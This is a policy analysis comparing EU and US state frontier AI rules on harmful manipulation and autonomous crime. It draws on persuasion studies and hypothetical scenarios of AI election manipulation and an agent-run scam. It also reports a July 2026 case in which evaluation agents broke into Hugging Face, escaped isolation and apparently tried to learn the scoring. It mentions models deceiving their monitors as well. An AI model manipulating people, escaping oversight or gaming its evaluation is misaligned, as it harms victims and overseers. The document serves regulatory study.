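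The Act's ban on manipulation is a separate rule that applies to finished AI systems, whereas the Code applies to the general-purpose models underneath. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities, to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. If a betting company built an app that used hidden cues to keep addicts gambling, Article 5 could make the app illegal whichever model it ran on. The model developer's job under the Code would be to assess before release whether the model makes large-scale manipulation significantly easier and, if so, to reduce the risk.

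Companies argued that the ban made the Code's entry unnecessary. The chairs had accepted a similar argument when they moved discrimination to the optional list, reasoning that other rules handled its risks better. The argument is weak for manipulation. European Partnership for Democracy points out that the ban is very hard to apply to elections, because someone must show both significant harm and a direct causal link to the system. The Act also treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a general-purpose model sold for office work is not intended for that, even if a customer uses it to deceive voters. Without the Code's entry, nobody would have to assess the risk of such use before the model went on sale.

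### Why the state laws do not reach it

The states' definition of catastrophic risk excludes manipulation in two ways. A rigged election causes none of the harms the definition covers, and persuading voters is not one of its three routes to harm. Adding manipulation as a fourth route would therefore change little by itself. Legislators would also have to recognise a new kind of harm and decide how much of it would be catastrophic.

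The three laws do not explain the omission. California's findings give examples of the dangers its legislators had in mind, such as AI-enabled hacking, but do not show whether they considered including manipulation and decided against it.

Free speech is a plausible reason, since American law gives political speech unusually strong protection, but the legislators did not record it in the statutes. The objections in the two industry documents that attacked the entry in Europe were about measurement and legal scope, not free speech.

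California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on who must comply with the state's frontier AI law. Because that advice doesn't cover which harms the law should include, it is unlikely to lead legislators to reconsider leaving out harmful manipulation.

### Should a frontier AI law cover manipulation?

The main reason to cover manipulation is that it can build up to very large harm without any single incident. Ten million private conversations over three months may include nothing an investigator could call an event. A law limited to incidents that cause 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage gives a developer no reason to look for this harm, even if its model could change the result of a national election.

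Other laws that protect elections mostly don't bind model developers, though opponents of listing manipulation can cite those laws to argue that a frontier AI law should stick to physical catastrophe. CDT notes that the Digital Services Act's risk assessments, which cover fundamental rights, apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that develops a model but runs no such platform has no duties under those rules, even if thousands of fake accounts run on its model.

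The vagueness objection has some force, since even supporters of the entry, such as European Partnership for Democracy, find it vague. This is a reason to improve the wording rather than delete it. The group has proposed naming concrete threats, including personalised messages that discourage people from voting, false information about voting procedures and forged election records. Such a list would give signatories something definite to test, but if it replaced the general wording, it would miss the cases of the deceived defence minister and the worthless investment. The state laws also use loose terms, and none of them defines "meaningful" human oversight.

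It is also hard to show that a model changed someone's mind. Voters hear from their families, television and the candidates, and nobody can rerun an election without the chatbot. This would be a serious problem for a law that punished developers after the event, and it is much of the reason Article 5 is difficult to use. It matters less for the Code, which requires a developer to estimate what its model makes possible, not to prove that the model changed anyone's vote. The developer still needs some evidence for its estimate, and it is hard to say whether tests can supply a usable threshold.

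Manipulation depends on both the model and the product, so the objection that it depends only on the product is half right. A model's ability to hold a convincing conversation comes largely from its training, while whoever builds the campaign supplies the fake accounts and the voter data. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should consider foreseeable software around the model, so they should not test it in complete isolation.

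The most serious objection is that the rule could restrict lawful speech, because better drafting would not remove that problem. A developer worried about harmful manipulation could make its model refuse to help with campaign leaflets, sermons and charity appeals, all of which try to change what people believe. The European Partnership for Democracy suggests restricting deepfakes and "hyper-personalisation" in elections. Those limits would hamper deceivers but might also stop a small party with no staff from rewriting its manifesto for farmers, students and pensioners.

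Defenders of the Code can reply that it restricts no speaker directly and lets developers choose their safeguards. It also lists freedom of expression among the interests that signatories must consider when searching for risks, and its recitals favour targeted safeguards that preserve a model's useful abilities. This is only a partial answer. The second draft expressly protected lawful expression in its entry on discrimination, but the chairs never added a similar protection to the entry on manipulation, though they could easily have done so.

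Covering manipulation would pose a further difficulty for the states because elected attorneys general enforce the laws in California, New York and Illinois. An elected politician would be judging whether a company had done enough about attempts to influence elections. The Commission is not elected in the same way, but it is also a political body, and a national government that had just lost an election might press it to act.

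### A campaign that reaches ten million voters

Suppose a group pays for access to a new model three months before an election in a large EU country. The model runs thousands of fake accounts that pose as local people and holds private conversations with ten million voters. It learns what each one cares about, invents quotations from one candidate, and tells some of that candidate's supporters that polling day has moved. If 1% of these voters switch from that candidate to the opponent and another 1% stay home instead of voting for the candidate, the margin shifts by 300,000 votes, because each switch counts twice. A candidate who would otherwise have won by 150,000 votes would lose.

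This campaign is harmful manipulation on any reading of the Code. The group has an aim, the audience is a large population, and the model deceives people and targets them personally without their knowledge. The risk also looks specific to an advanced model, because no earlier tool could have kept up ten million tailored conversations. A developer that could foresee such a campaign would have to estimate the risk beforehand and could release the model only if it judged the risk acceptable. If the group had instead used the model to write one false article and posted it ten million times, the developer could argue that any cheap model would have done as well.

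Under the state laws the campaign is not a catastrophic risk, however many voters it reaches. If the model had escaped its developer and run the campaign by itself, that would satisfy the route for evading control, but there would still be no deaths, injuries or property damage. If a false report of an attack on a polling station caused a stampede that killed 60 people, the harm would be large enough, but a campaign directed by a human would fit none of the three routes. If an unsupervised model deceived voters into donating more than $1 billion, that might count as theft by false pretences, which falls under autonomous criminal conduct.

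If the ten million voters were American, nothing would change under the state laws. It would be slightly less clear that the Code covered the case, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. But signatories assess models before release, and a model that can manipulate American voters can probably manipulate European voters too.

The two regimes also differ on what the developer must report. According to CDT, a serious incident under the AI Act includes an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a signatory that traced the campaign to its model might well have to report it. The state laws would not require a developer to report that its model had deceived ten million voters, though they might require a report if the model had deceived the people monitoring it.

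## Can a developer set a measurable threshold for harmful manipulation?

A developer can set a measurable threshold for harmful manipulation, because researchers can already measure how much a conversation with a model changes people's opinions. It is much harder to justify the threshold by showing that a model becomes dangerous to a whole society at a particular score. The Code asks for both the measurement and the justification.

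### What Measure 4.1 requires

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one not yet reached. The tiers may also incorporate the model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do), risk estimates, and other suitable measures.

A company must set tiers for each of the four specified systemic risks, including manipulation, so it cannot decide that this risk is too vague to measure and instead rely on a panel of advisers to judge each new model.

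In its framework, the signatory must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and its safety margin must allow for tests that miss some of the model's capabilities.

A measurable threshold suits hacking because a model either breaks into a test network or fails to. Vanschoren (2025) called cybersecurity testing quite mature but manipulation testing "in its early stages" in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. His examples of manipulation tests include OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into handing over money. A developer can run such a test cheaply and often,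 but it learns little about whether the model could fool a voter without experiments on people.

### AI against expert human persuaders

The strongest evidence on current models comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

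The researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversations did. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, or about 13 points further than the control conversations.

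Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised their effect by about one point, which could easily be chance. The gap between the coached debaters and the AI closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. It normally replied at once with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI seems to win mostly through volume, because it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and only about 12 when slowed.

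In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

Taken together, the models in these experiments, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were already more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. A signatory could still use that comparison to define a lower tier with safeguards attached, much as it might compare a novice with a specialist in biology, but it would need another tier above it.

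The results bear on the models' ability to persuade, which underlies the risk the Code names, but only indirectly on the harm. They do not show that any of these models can distort the beliefs of a large population. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, which is not manipulation in itself, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation.

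### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation more directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Across nine studies, participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read flip cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them.

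The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in half of those conversations. In the other half, they told it only to pursue its goal, without deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation. Participants then made decisions that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The researchers explained afterwards that the non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

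Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's responses when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not.

More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, the model usually did better than the cards, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On health, the version without the instruction was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already held. Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US.

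A developer could use these findings to design its tests. Measuring only how often a model uses manipulative techniques would show the model's propensities, which the Code allows only as an addition to capabilities. Testing only British opinions on policy would reveal little about Indian investors, and perhaps little about Polish voters.

The study has large gaps as evidence about the risk the Code describes, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one person talking to one model, and only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or societies. It does not test the model as a tool for writing someone else's propaganda, although the Code's entry is about what a model enables. The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so they used low-stakes choices as a stand-in. Tests of biological risk have a similar limit, since researchers do not let novices grow a real pathogen to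 find out whether a chatbot helped them.

### The choice of comparison

A persuasion score depends heavily on what the AI is compared with. Hackenburg and colleagues report leads of very different sizes for the same kind of AI.

| Compared with | The AI's lead on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| An unrelated chat | About 13 points |
| Ordinary people | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
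| The best performers in a tournament of ordinary people | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | None |

A developer that set its threshold at a five-point lead could report its model as above or below that threshold, depending on whom it hired for the comparison. The Code does not specify a comparison, so two signatories could set the same number and mean different things by it.

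Comparing a model with an unrelated chat measures the model's whole effect, including what a good leaflet would have achieved. Comparing it with written material, as Google DeepMind did, measures only what the conversation adds, so the result depends on how good the written material is. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually effective, and this may partly explain why the model did poorly on health.

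Comparing a model with a human expert leaves out cost, though it seems the most natural choice if the worry is that AI will replace skilled propagandists. Suppose a campaign wanted to hold ten million conversations of 14 minutes each, like those in the experiments. That would take 2.3 million hours, or about 4,700 people working 500 hours each, and would cost £28 million at the £12 an hour the researchers paid ordinary persuaders. A model only as persuasive as an expert debater could do the same work without the campaign recruiting any staff. The model would show no lead over the expert in a test, but it would give the campaign something it could hardly have got otherwise.

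The Code's phrase "significantly enhancing" probably implies a comparison with what the same group could do without the model. That comparison should account for the group's budget, and it is harder to run in a laboratory than a contest with debaters.

### From one conversation to a population

Multiplying a test result by the number of people a campaign could reach can mislead. In the experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. By this method, a campaign that reached five million opponents of a proposal would win over 2.4 million of them and could swing almost any referendum.

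That figure would be far too high for a real campaign, because most people would ignore a stranger's message or stop replying after a minute, and the other side would be campaigning too. The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up to the donation experiment, about four and a half months later, found no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

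How much the fading matters depends on how soon people vote after the conversations. If a campaign started talking to voters a year before an election, little of the effect would remain by the vote unless the campaign kept going, whereas very little would be lost if it started the weekend before. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

User numbers matter at least as much as persuasiveness. A model that moves opinions by 3 points and discusses politics with 50 million people could do more harm than one that moves them by 15 points and reaches 50,000. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about online content in general, whose audience size varies far more than its persuasiveness.

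A signatory can include user numbers in a tier but cannot base a tier on them alone, because they are not a capability. Before release, the developer can only forecast user numbers.

Very little of this evidence applies to high-stakes decision-makers, the other target in the Code's definition. None of the experiments tried to mislead a minister or a judge. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less), so experts may be harder to persuade. Even so, a well-informed member of the public is very different from a defence minister with advisers and secret briefings. A developer could run exercises with retired officials, but it would struggle to recruit enough of them for a precise result, and an afternoon's exercise could not reproduce six months of deception.

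The Code requires that a test be a good enough proxy for behaviour outside the test, which it calls external validity. It suggests that a signatory might show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world. A manipulation test will differ in many ways, and a developer cannot tell from a list of them how much risk each one adds or removes.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves them free to weigh them, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. This distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply to an AI that makes 37 factual claims in 15 minutes, because the reader might be learning a lot or might not have time to object.

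Across the groups in the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot inaccurate claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt the persuader had made things up. A model that lies and a model that tells the truth could therefore get very similar scores on a test of opinion change, and a threshold based on that score alone would treat an honest adviser on giving up smoking as no less dangerous than an equally persuasive fraudster.

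Counting manipulative techniques has the opposite weakness. In the Google DeepMind study, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less opinion change, and attacks on an out-group with more. This evidence is weak because the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, but it gives developers little reason to use such a count to measure danger.

A better test might measure whether the model can make people believe something false. For example, researchers could invent a town, tell participants its voting rules, and let the model try to convince them that polling day had moved. Afterwards they would explain the deception, as the Google DeepMind team did. A false belief about polling day would clearly be a distortion, and the developer could count how many participants held it. The test would still miss campaigns that mislead people with selected true facts.

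The evidence on personalised targeting, which the Code also names, is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study that found personalisation added little and factual detail mattered more. A signatory cannot yet assume that access to a voter's personal data makes a model much more dangerous, but it would be unwise to rule this out.

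### Work by the signatories and the AI Office

The Code requires signatories to write scenarios describing how each systemic risk might come about. They discussed scenarios for manipulation at a meeting in March 2026, where Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, proposed sorting them by context of exposure, roughly the setting in which a person encounters the model's influence. One scenario might involve a person asking a chatbot about an election, another a person getting a message from a fake account, and a third an official reading a briefing written by a model.

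Sorting scenarios this way would help a developer choose a suitable comparison for each setting. The developer could compare the chatbot with a web search, the fake account with a paid human operator, and the briefing with a human adviser's work. The differences between subjects in the Google DeepMind study also suggest that a single score for every setting would be misleading. But sorting scenarios does not determine how much influence is too much in any of them.

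When the signatories met again on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to assess systemic risks using data on how people use a model after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The summary does not mention manipulation, but such data could supply the user numbers that laboratory tests lack. For example, a developer might notice one customer running 50,000 near-identical political conversations, but only after release, when some of the harm might already have happened.

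Participants at the meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer might go ahead with its own model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wants signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional cases and with safeguards. For manipulation, a developer could try to invoke such a clause almost immediately, because models from several companies are already very persuasive.

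The AI Office is also seeking outside help through a call for tenders, published as *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which has a separate lot for harmful manipulation. Contractors are to hold workshops with the Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds", as well as tests that stay private to the Commission. If that work succeeds, the Office will have its own thresholds to compare with the signatories', and it would probably ask a company with a much looser threshold to explain the difference.

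### An illustrative tier

The following tier is an invented illustration. It does not come from the Code or from any company's framework.

In this illustrative threshold, a model reaches the tier if it meets three conditions. First, with its safeguards off and instructions to use false claims, it moves the political opinions of a representative sample of adults in several EU countries by at least 20 points on a 100-point scale in one text conversation, compared with an unrelated chat. Second, at least 5 of those points remain a month later. Third, one customer could hold 100,000 such conversations in a week.

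The tier is about capabilities, and a developer could measure every part of it. Its 20-point figure is well above the 13 or so points in the published experiments, so current models might not have reached the tier. The available evidence supports some of the tier's terms much better than others.

| Term | Current evidence | Can a developer fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points in one conversation | About 13 points for models told to persuade with information | Yes, by repeating the experiment on the new model |
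| Instructions to use false claims | Google DeepMind's instructions to manipulate often added little, but the study did not isolate the effect of false claims | Only with a new experiment |
| Adults in several EU countries | Mostly British, American and Indian participants | Only with new samples |
| 5 points left after a month | 1.9 points left after five to ten months | Yes, but the test adds a month before release |
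| 100,000 conversations a week | Models reply almost instantly, but nobody knows how many strangers would answer | The capacity, but not the response |

The tier leaves out high-stakes decision-makers, for whom a signatory would need a separate one.

A developer would also have to explain why it chose 20 points and not 10 or 30, and it could not get the answer from the experiments. It could try working backwards from a scenario. In the earlier example of a candidate leading by 150,000 votes, slightly more than 75,000 switches would reverse the result. If one conversation in ten produced a switch, the campaign would need about 750,000 conversations. If one person in fifty agreed to talk, it would have to contact about 37.5 million people. A model twice as persuasive would cut that to about 19 million.

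Measure 3.3 of the Code asks signatories for this kind of modelling, but the result is only as reliable as its assumptions. Persuasion experiments could help estimate the one-in-ten figure, although they measure opinions on policies rather than votes. They cannot help estimate the one-in-fifty figure, because the researchers paid participants to talk. If one person in five agreed to talk, rather than one in fifty, the campaign would need to contact only 3.75 million people, and a model far below the 20-point tier could reverse the election.

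The safety margin has to cover this uncertainty, so a developer might add safeguards at 10 points, below what models achieved in the published experiments. It would then need safeguards against manipulation now, such as limits on how many political conversations one customer can run, and would reserve the 20-point tier for stronger measures.

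## What does the autonomous crime route in the state laws cover?

Only the three state laws name serious crimes that a model commits while nobody is supervising it, whereas harmful manipulation is named only in the EU rules. The state clause covers a frontier model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" if the conduct is a cyberattack, or if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a human done it. As with the other harm routes, the conduct must also threaten harm above the laws' casualty or damage threshold in a single incident.

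The clause lists only a few crimes and leaves out careless killing, arson and some kinds of fraud. It also does not cover any crime committed under proper human supervision. Earlier bills in California and New York covered much more.

### The elements of the clause

The model must commit the act itself, as when an agent finds compromising photographs, writes to the victim and collects the payment. A chatbot that drafts a blackmail letter for a criminal to send has only helped with the extortion. The definition covers development, storage and use as well as deployment, so a crime by a model in the developer's own test environment can count even if the model was never released.

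The condition about oversight is harder to apply. Someone who approves each payment is clearly providing meaningful oversight, and someone who starts a model and never looks at it again is not, but many real arrangements will fall in between. For example, an operator might read a daily summary of what 3,000 agents have done. If an agent left its own theft out of the summary, she could not use it to stop the theft, and it is hard to call her oversight meaningful. Automatic monitoring does not help the developer until it alerts a person, since the clause requires human oversight.

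The clause does not specify whose oversight counts, so a criminal's own supervision seems to be enough to take a crime outside it. A gang that uses a model to steal $2 billion creates a catastrophic risk under this route only if it leaves the model unsupervised. One possible reason for this distinction is that the police can charge a supervisor, whereas an unsupervised model may leave nobody obvious to charge. But safety frameworks exist to prevent harm, and the victims lose the same amount in both cases.

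A cyberattack counts whether or not it would be a crime if a human committed it. Any other conduct by the model counts only if it would be one of four crimes if a human committed it. The laws do not specify which criminal code defines those crimes, which matters most for assault. In California assault is an attempt to injure someone, in New York it generally requires an actual injury, and in Illinois it means making someone fear a blow, while the blow itself is a separate crime called battery. These differences will seldom decide a case, because a developer must also find a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

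The crimes left off the list matter more. Suppose an agent runs a railway's signals and ignores repeated fault warnings to keep the trains on time, and 80 passengers die. A human controller might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list. An attorney general would have to argue that the agent's recklessness was extreme enough to count as murder, or that the agent had evaded someone's control.

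Theft includes "theft by false pretense", or getting people to hand over property by lying to them. That covers the most common kind of fraud, which may explain why Davis Wright Tremaine lists fraud as a separate crime in its summary of the Illinois law. The act published by the Illinois General Assembly does not list fraud, and neither did an earlier version of the bill. Adding it would make the route wider. For example, if an agent managing an apartment block forged fire-safety certificates to finish its tasks on schedule, and a fire then badly injured 70 tenants, the agent would have committed fraud but not theft, because nobody handed over property relying on the certificates.

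### Crimes that require intent

Whether an act is murder, extortion or theft depends partly on what the person intended. For example, a traveller who takes someone else's suitcase from an airport carousel because she thinks it is her own has not committed theft. The state laws compare a model's conduct with the same conduct by a human, but they do not specify what this hypothetical human intends.

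SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to California's SB 53, was clearer about criminal intent. In June 2024 it covered conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if committed by a human "with the requisite mental state", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). A reader of that text would assume the intent and look only at the act. SB 53 dropped the phrase, and the committee's papers do not explain why. The current clause can therefore be read in at least three ways.

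| Reading | An agent pays suppliers twice because of a software fault | An agent sends money to an account it opened and alters the books to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The model must really intend the crime | Not theft | Theft only if the model can have intentions |
| Assume the human's criminal intent | Theft | Theft |
| Infer intent from the conduct, as with a person | Not theft | Theft |

Assuming intent would make the clause too broad, because every expensive mistake would count as theft. But if the clause requires real intent, a developer could claim that its models are incapable of theft and that most of the clause never applies, since people dispute whether today's models intend anything. Legislators probably would not have listed crimes that require intent if they thought a model could not commit them.

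The most workable reading is to infer intent from conduct, much as courts already do with people. The evidence would be the model's messages, the order of its actions and any steps it took to hide them. A model may also write out its reasoning as it works, though that text does not always accurately explain the behaviour.

This reading still leaves awkward cases, because a language model can invent a fact and then act on it. An agent might make up an email from the finance director authorising a transfer, then make the transfer. A human who made the transfer while honestly believing the email existed would not be guilty of theft. Developers could describe many losses as mistakes of this kind.

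The uncertainty matters less here than in a criminal trial, because nobody is prosecuting the model. The clause only determines which risks a developer's framework must cover, and the developer has to judge whether its model could foreseeably behave as a thief would. One way to test this is to give an agent control of a simulated company's accounts and check whether it diverts money and conceals the transfer. The developer can also choose an interpretation of the clause and explain it, since the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

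### How the list of crimes shrank

The clause has been through several versions in two states.

| Version | Human involvement | Crimes covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, June 2024 | The model acts "autonomously" | Any serious or violent felony |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Limited human oversight | Almost any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| New York's first RAISE Act, 2025 | No meaningful human intervention | Almost any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
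| California's SB 53, July 2025 | "Limited human intervention" | Extortion, theft, and any serious or violent felony |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |

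In 2024 California's legislators tried to cover nearly every kind of serious autonomous crime. The June version of SB 1047 had a final category for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The version both chambers passed in late August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), added reckless and grossly negligent crimes to the list and would have covered the railway agent.

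Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He then convened a group of frontier AI experts, which reported in June 2025, and the legislature tried to put the group's recommendations into law with SB 53.

SB 53's autonomous crime clause was narrowed before the text was final. In July 2025 it still covered any serious or violent felony, which in California includes arson, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September it covered only murder, assault, extortion and theft. The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" human involvement also narrowed it. If a fraudster checked on a model once a week, the July text would have applied, but under the final text a developer can argue that the weekly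 check was meaningful supervision.

Two less obvious cuts matter at least as much. The July text listed cyberattacks separately and covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" one, with or without supervision. The final version moved cyberattacks into the autonomous crime clause and dropped assistance. This weakens the argument that California's findings on AI-enabled hacking extend the law to supervised attacks, because legislators replaced a text that covered them.

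The July definition also counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted one counts only a single incident. Large frauds are usually schemes, so this cut affects theft more than any other crime on the list. The casualty threshold also fell from 100 people to 50, which made the definition slightly wider.

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It names the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Three other business groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, and Anthropic supported it. The committee explains why the bill was narrowed, but not why theft stayed on the list and arson did not.

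New York replaced its wider clause with California's definition in its 2026 amendment, published by the New York State Senate. Illinois adopted the same definition a few months later. So the list in all three laws came from one negotiation in Sacramento in the summer of 2025.

### Lawlessness in the Code

The Code has no entry for autonomous crime, but it comes close in two places. One is the specified risk of loss of control. If a user tells an agent to manage a budget and it steals from the company's customers instead, nobody wanted the theft, and people may be losing the ability to direct the agent. But a model that steals because its user told it to is still under at least the user's control, so the loss-of-control entry fits that case poorly. The state clause covers both cases, as long as nobody is supervising the model.

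The other is "lawlessness", which Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code lists among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk. It means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. This is much wider than the state list. It includes manslaughter, arson and forgery, as well as breaches of privacy or contract that are not crimes. It applies whether or not anyone is supervising the model, and there is no minimum harm.

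It also largely avoids the problem of intent, because a developer only has to decide whether a model acted with reasonable regard for the law, not whether it meant to steal. The railway agent that ignored fault warnings would easily fail the reasonable regard test.

But lawlessness is a source of risk rather than a specified systemic risk, so signatories have to do less about it. They don't have to set a tier for it or decide whether the model's lawlessness is acceptable in itself, but they do consider it when they analyse other risks. For example, two models may be equally good at breaking into networks, but one stops and asks when a task seems to require an illegal step, while the other goes ahead. The second should be rated the higher cyber risk, even if both have reached the same tier of hacking ability.

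When a signatory looks for further risks, it might also conclude that large-scale theft by agents is a systemic risk in its own right, which would call for a full assessment. That depends on its own analysis, so one signatory might write a chapter on autonomous theft while another might mention lawlessness in a sentence about cyberattacks. Under the state laws, a large frontier developer must cover autonomous theft if its models create a foreseeable and material risk of it on the necessary scale.

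### A $1.2 billion investment scam

Suppose someone tells an agent to make money, gives it a bank account and stops paying attention. The agent invents an investment fund with a ten-year record of high returns. It builds a website, answers questions from investors around the clock and uses new deposits to pay the few who ask for their money back. Over five months, 40,000 people invest $30,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total, before the fund collapses.

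The conduct fits the state clause well. The agent told the lies and took the money, and one instruction at the start is hardly meaningful supervision. The invented record is a false pretence, and if a human had lied this repeatedly, most juries would infer an intent to steal.

The amount is less certain. If the agent had repaid $250 million to early investors, the victims' combined net loss would be $950 million, below the threshold. The laws do not specify whether loss of property means everything the thief took or only what the victims never got back. If the victims had bought shares in the fund, a developer might also argue that their losses don't count because the laws exclude falls in the value of equity. That argument is weak because the shares were never worth anything and the victims lost cash.

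The hardest question is whether 40,000 payments over five months are a single incident. An attorney general could argue that there was one fund, one false record and one collapse, and in California could add that courts must construe the law liberally. The developer would reply that the words "scheme, or course of conduct" used to cover such a case, and that the legislature removed them. The developer's argument seems slightly stronger. As in the ransomware example, this argument would help the developer much less before a release, because such a model could probably also cheat one large pension fund out of the whole $1.2 billion.

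The Code does not name scams among its specified systemic risks, but this one could count as harmful manipulation because the agent strategically deceives people in conversations tailored to each of them. It is unclear whether the scam reaches enough people. The 40,000 investors are not obviously a large population, but if only one in 500 of the people the agent approached invested, it approached 20 million. A signatory would also have to consider the scam when looking for other risks.

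### What developers must report afterwards

Developers assess catastrophic risks in advance and must report critical safety incidents to the state after they happen. A critical safety incident can be a loss of control that injures someone, unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It can also be a model deceiving its developer, if this happens outside a suitable test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

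This definition narrowed along with the list of crimes. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model autonomously did something its user had not requested or important controls failed, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted any loss of control that damaged property, any theft of weights, and any deception of the developer outside a suitable test. The September amendments limited some of these categories to events that cause harm. They also removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, so an escaped model that destroyed $900 million of data without hurting anyone would not be reportable under that category.

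If the scam counts as a single incident, a catastrophic risk has materialised and the developer must report it. If it counts as a series of incidents, no category applies, because nobody died or was hurt and the agent deceived investors, not its developer. The developer could then learn that its model had taken $1.2 billion from 40,000 people and have no duty under these laws to report it. The state could still find out, because members of the public can also submit reports.

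Reports are exempt from public records requests. The public will learn about them mainly from anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents took part. It concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

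Of the state laws, only California's was in force, and the conduct appears to fit two of its harm routes. First, it was a cyberattack that OpenAI's staff had not directed, though they had set up the evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff identified their agents as the likely culprits on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended. Second, the agents had escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them, which looks like evading their developer's control.

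The break-in was not a catastrophe under the state laws, because nobody has reported casualties or losses near their thresholds. But the definition covers foreseeable risks, and after July 2026 a developer of similar agents would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an unsupervised cyberattack. The developer could still argue that such an attack was unlikely to cause $1 billion of damage.

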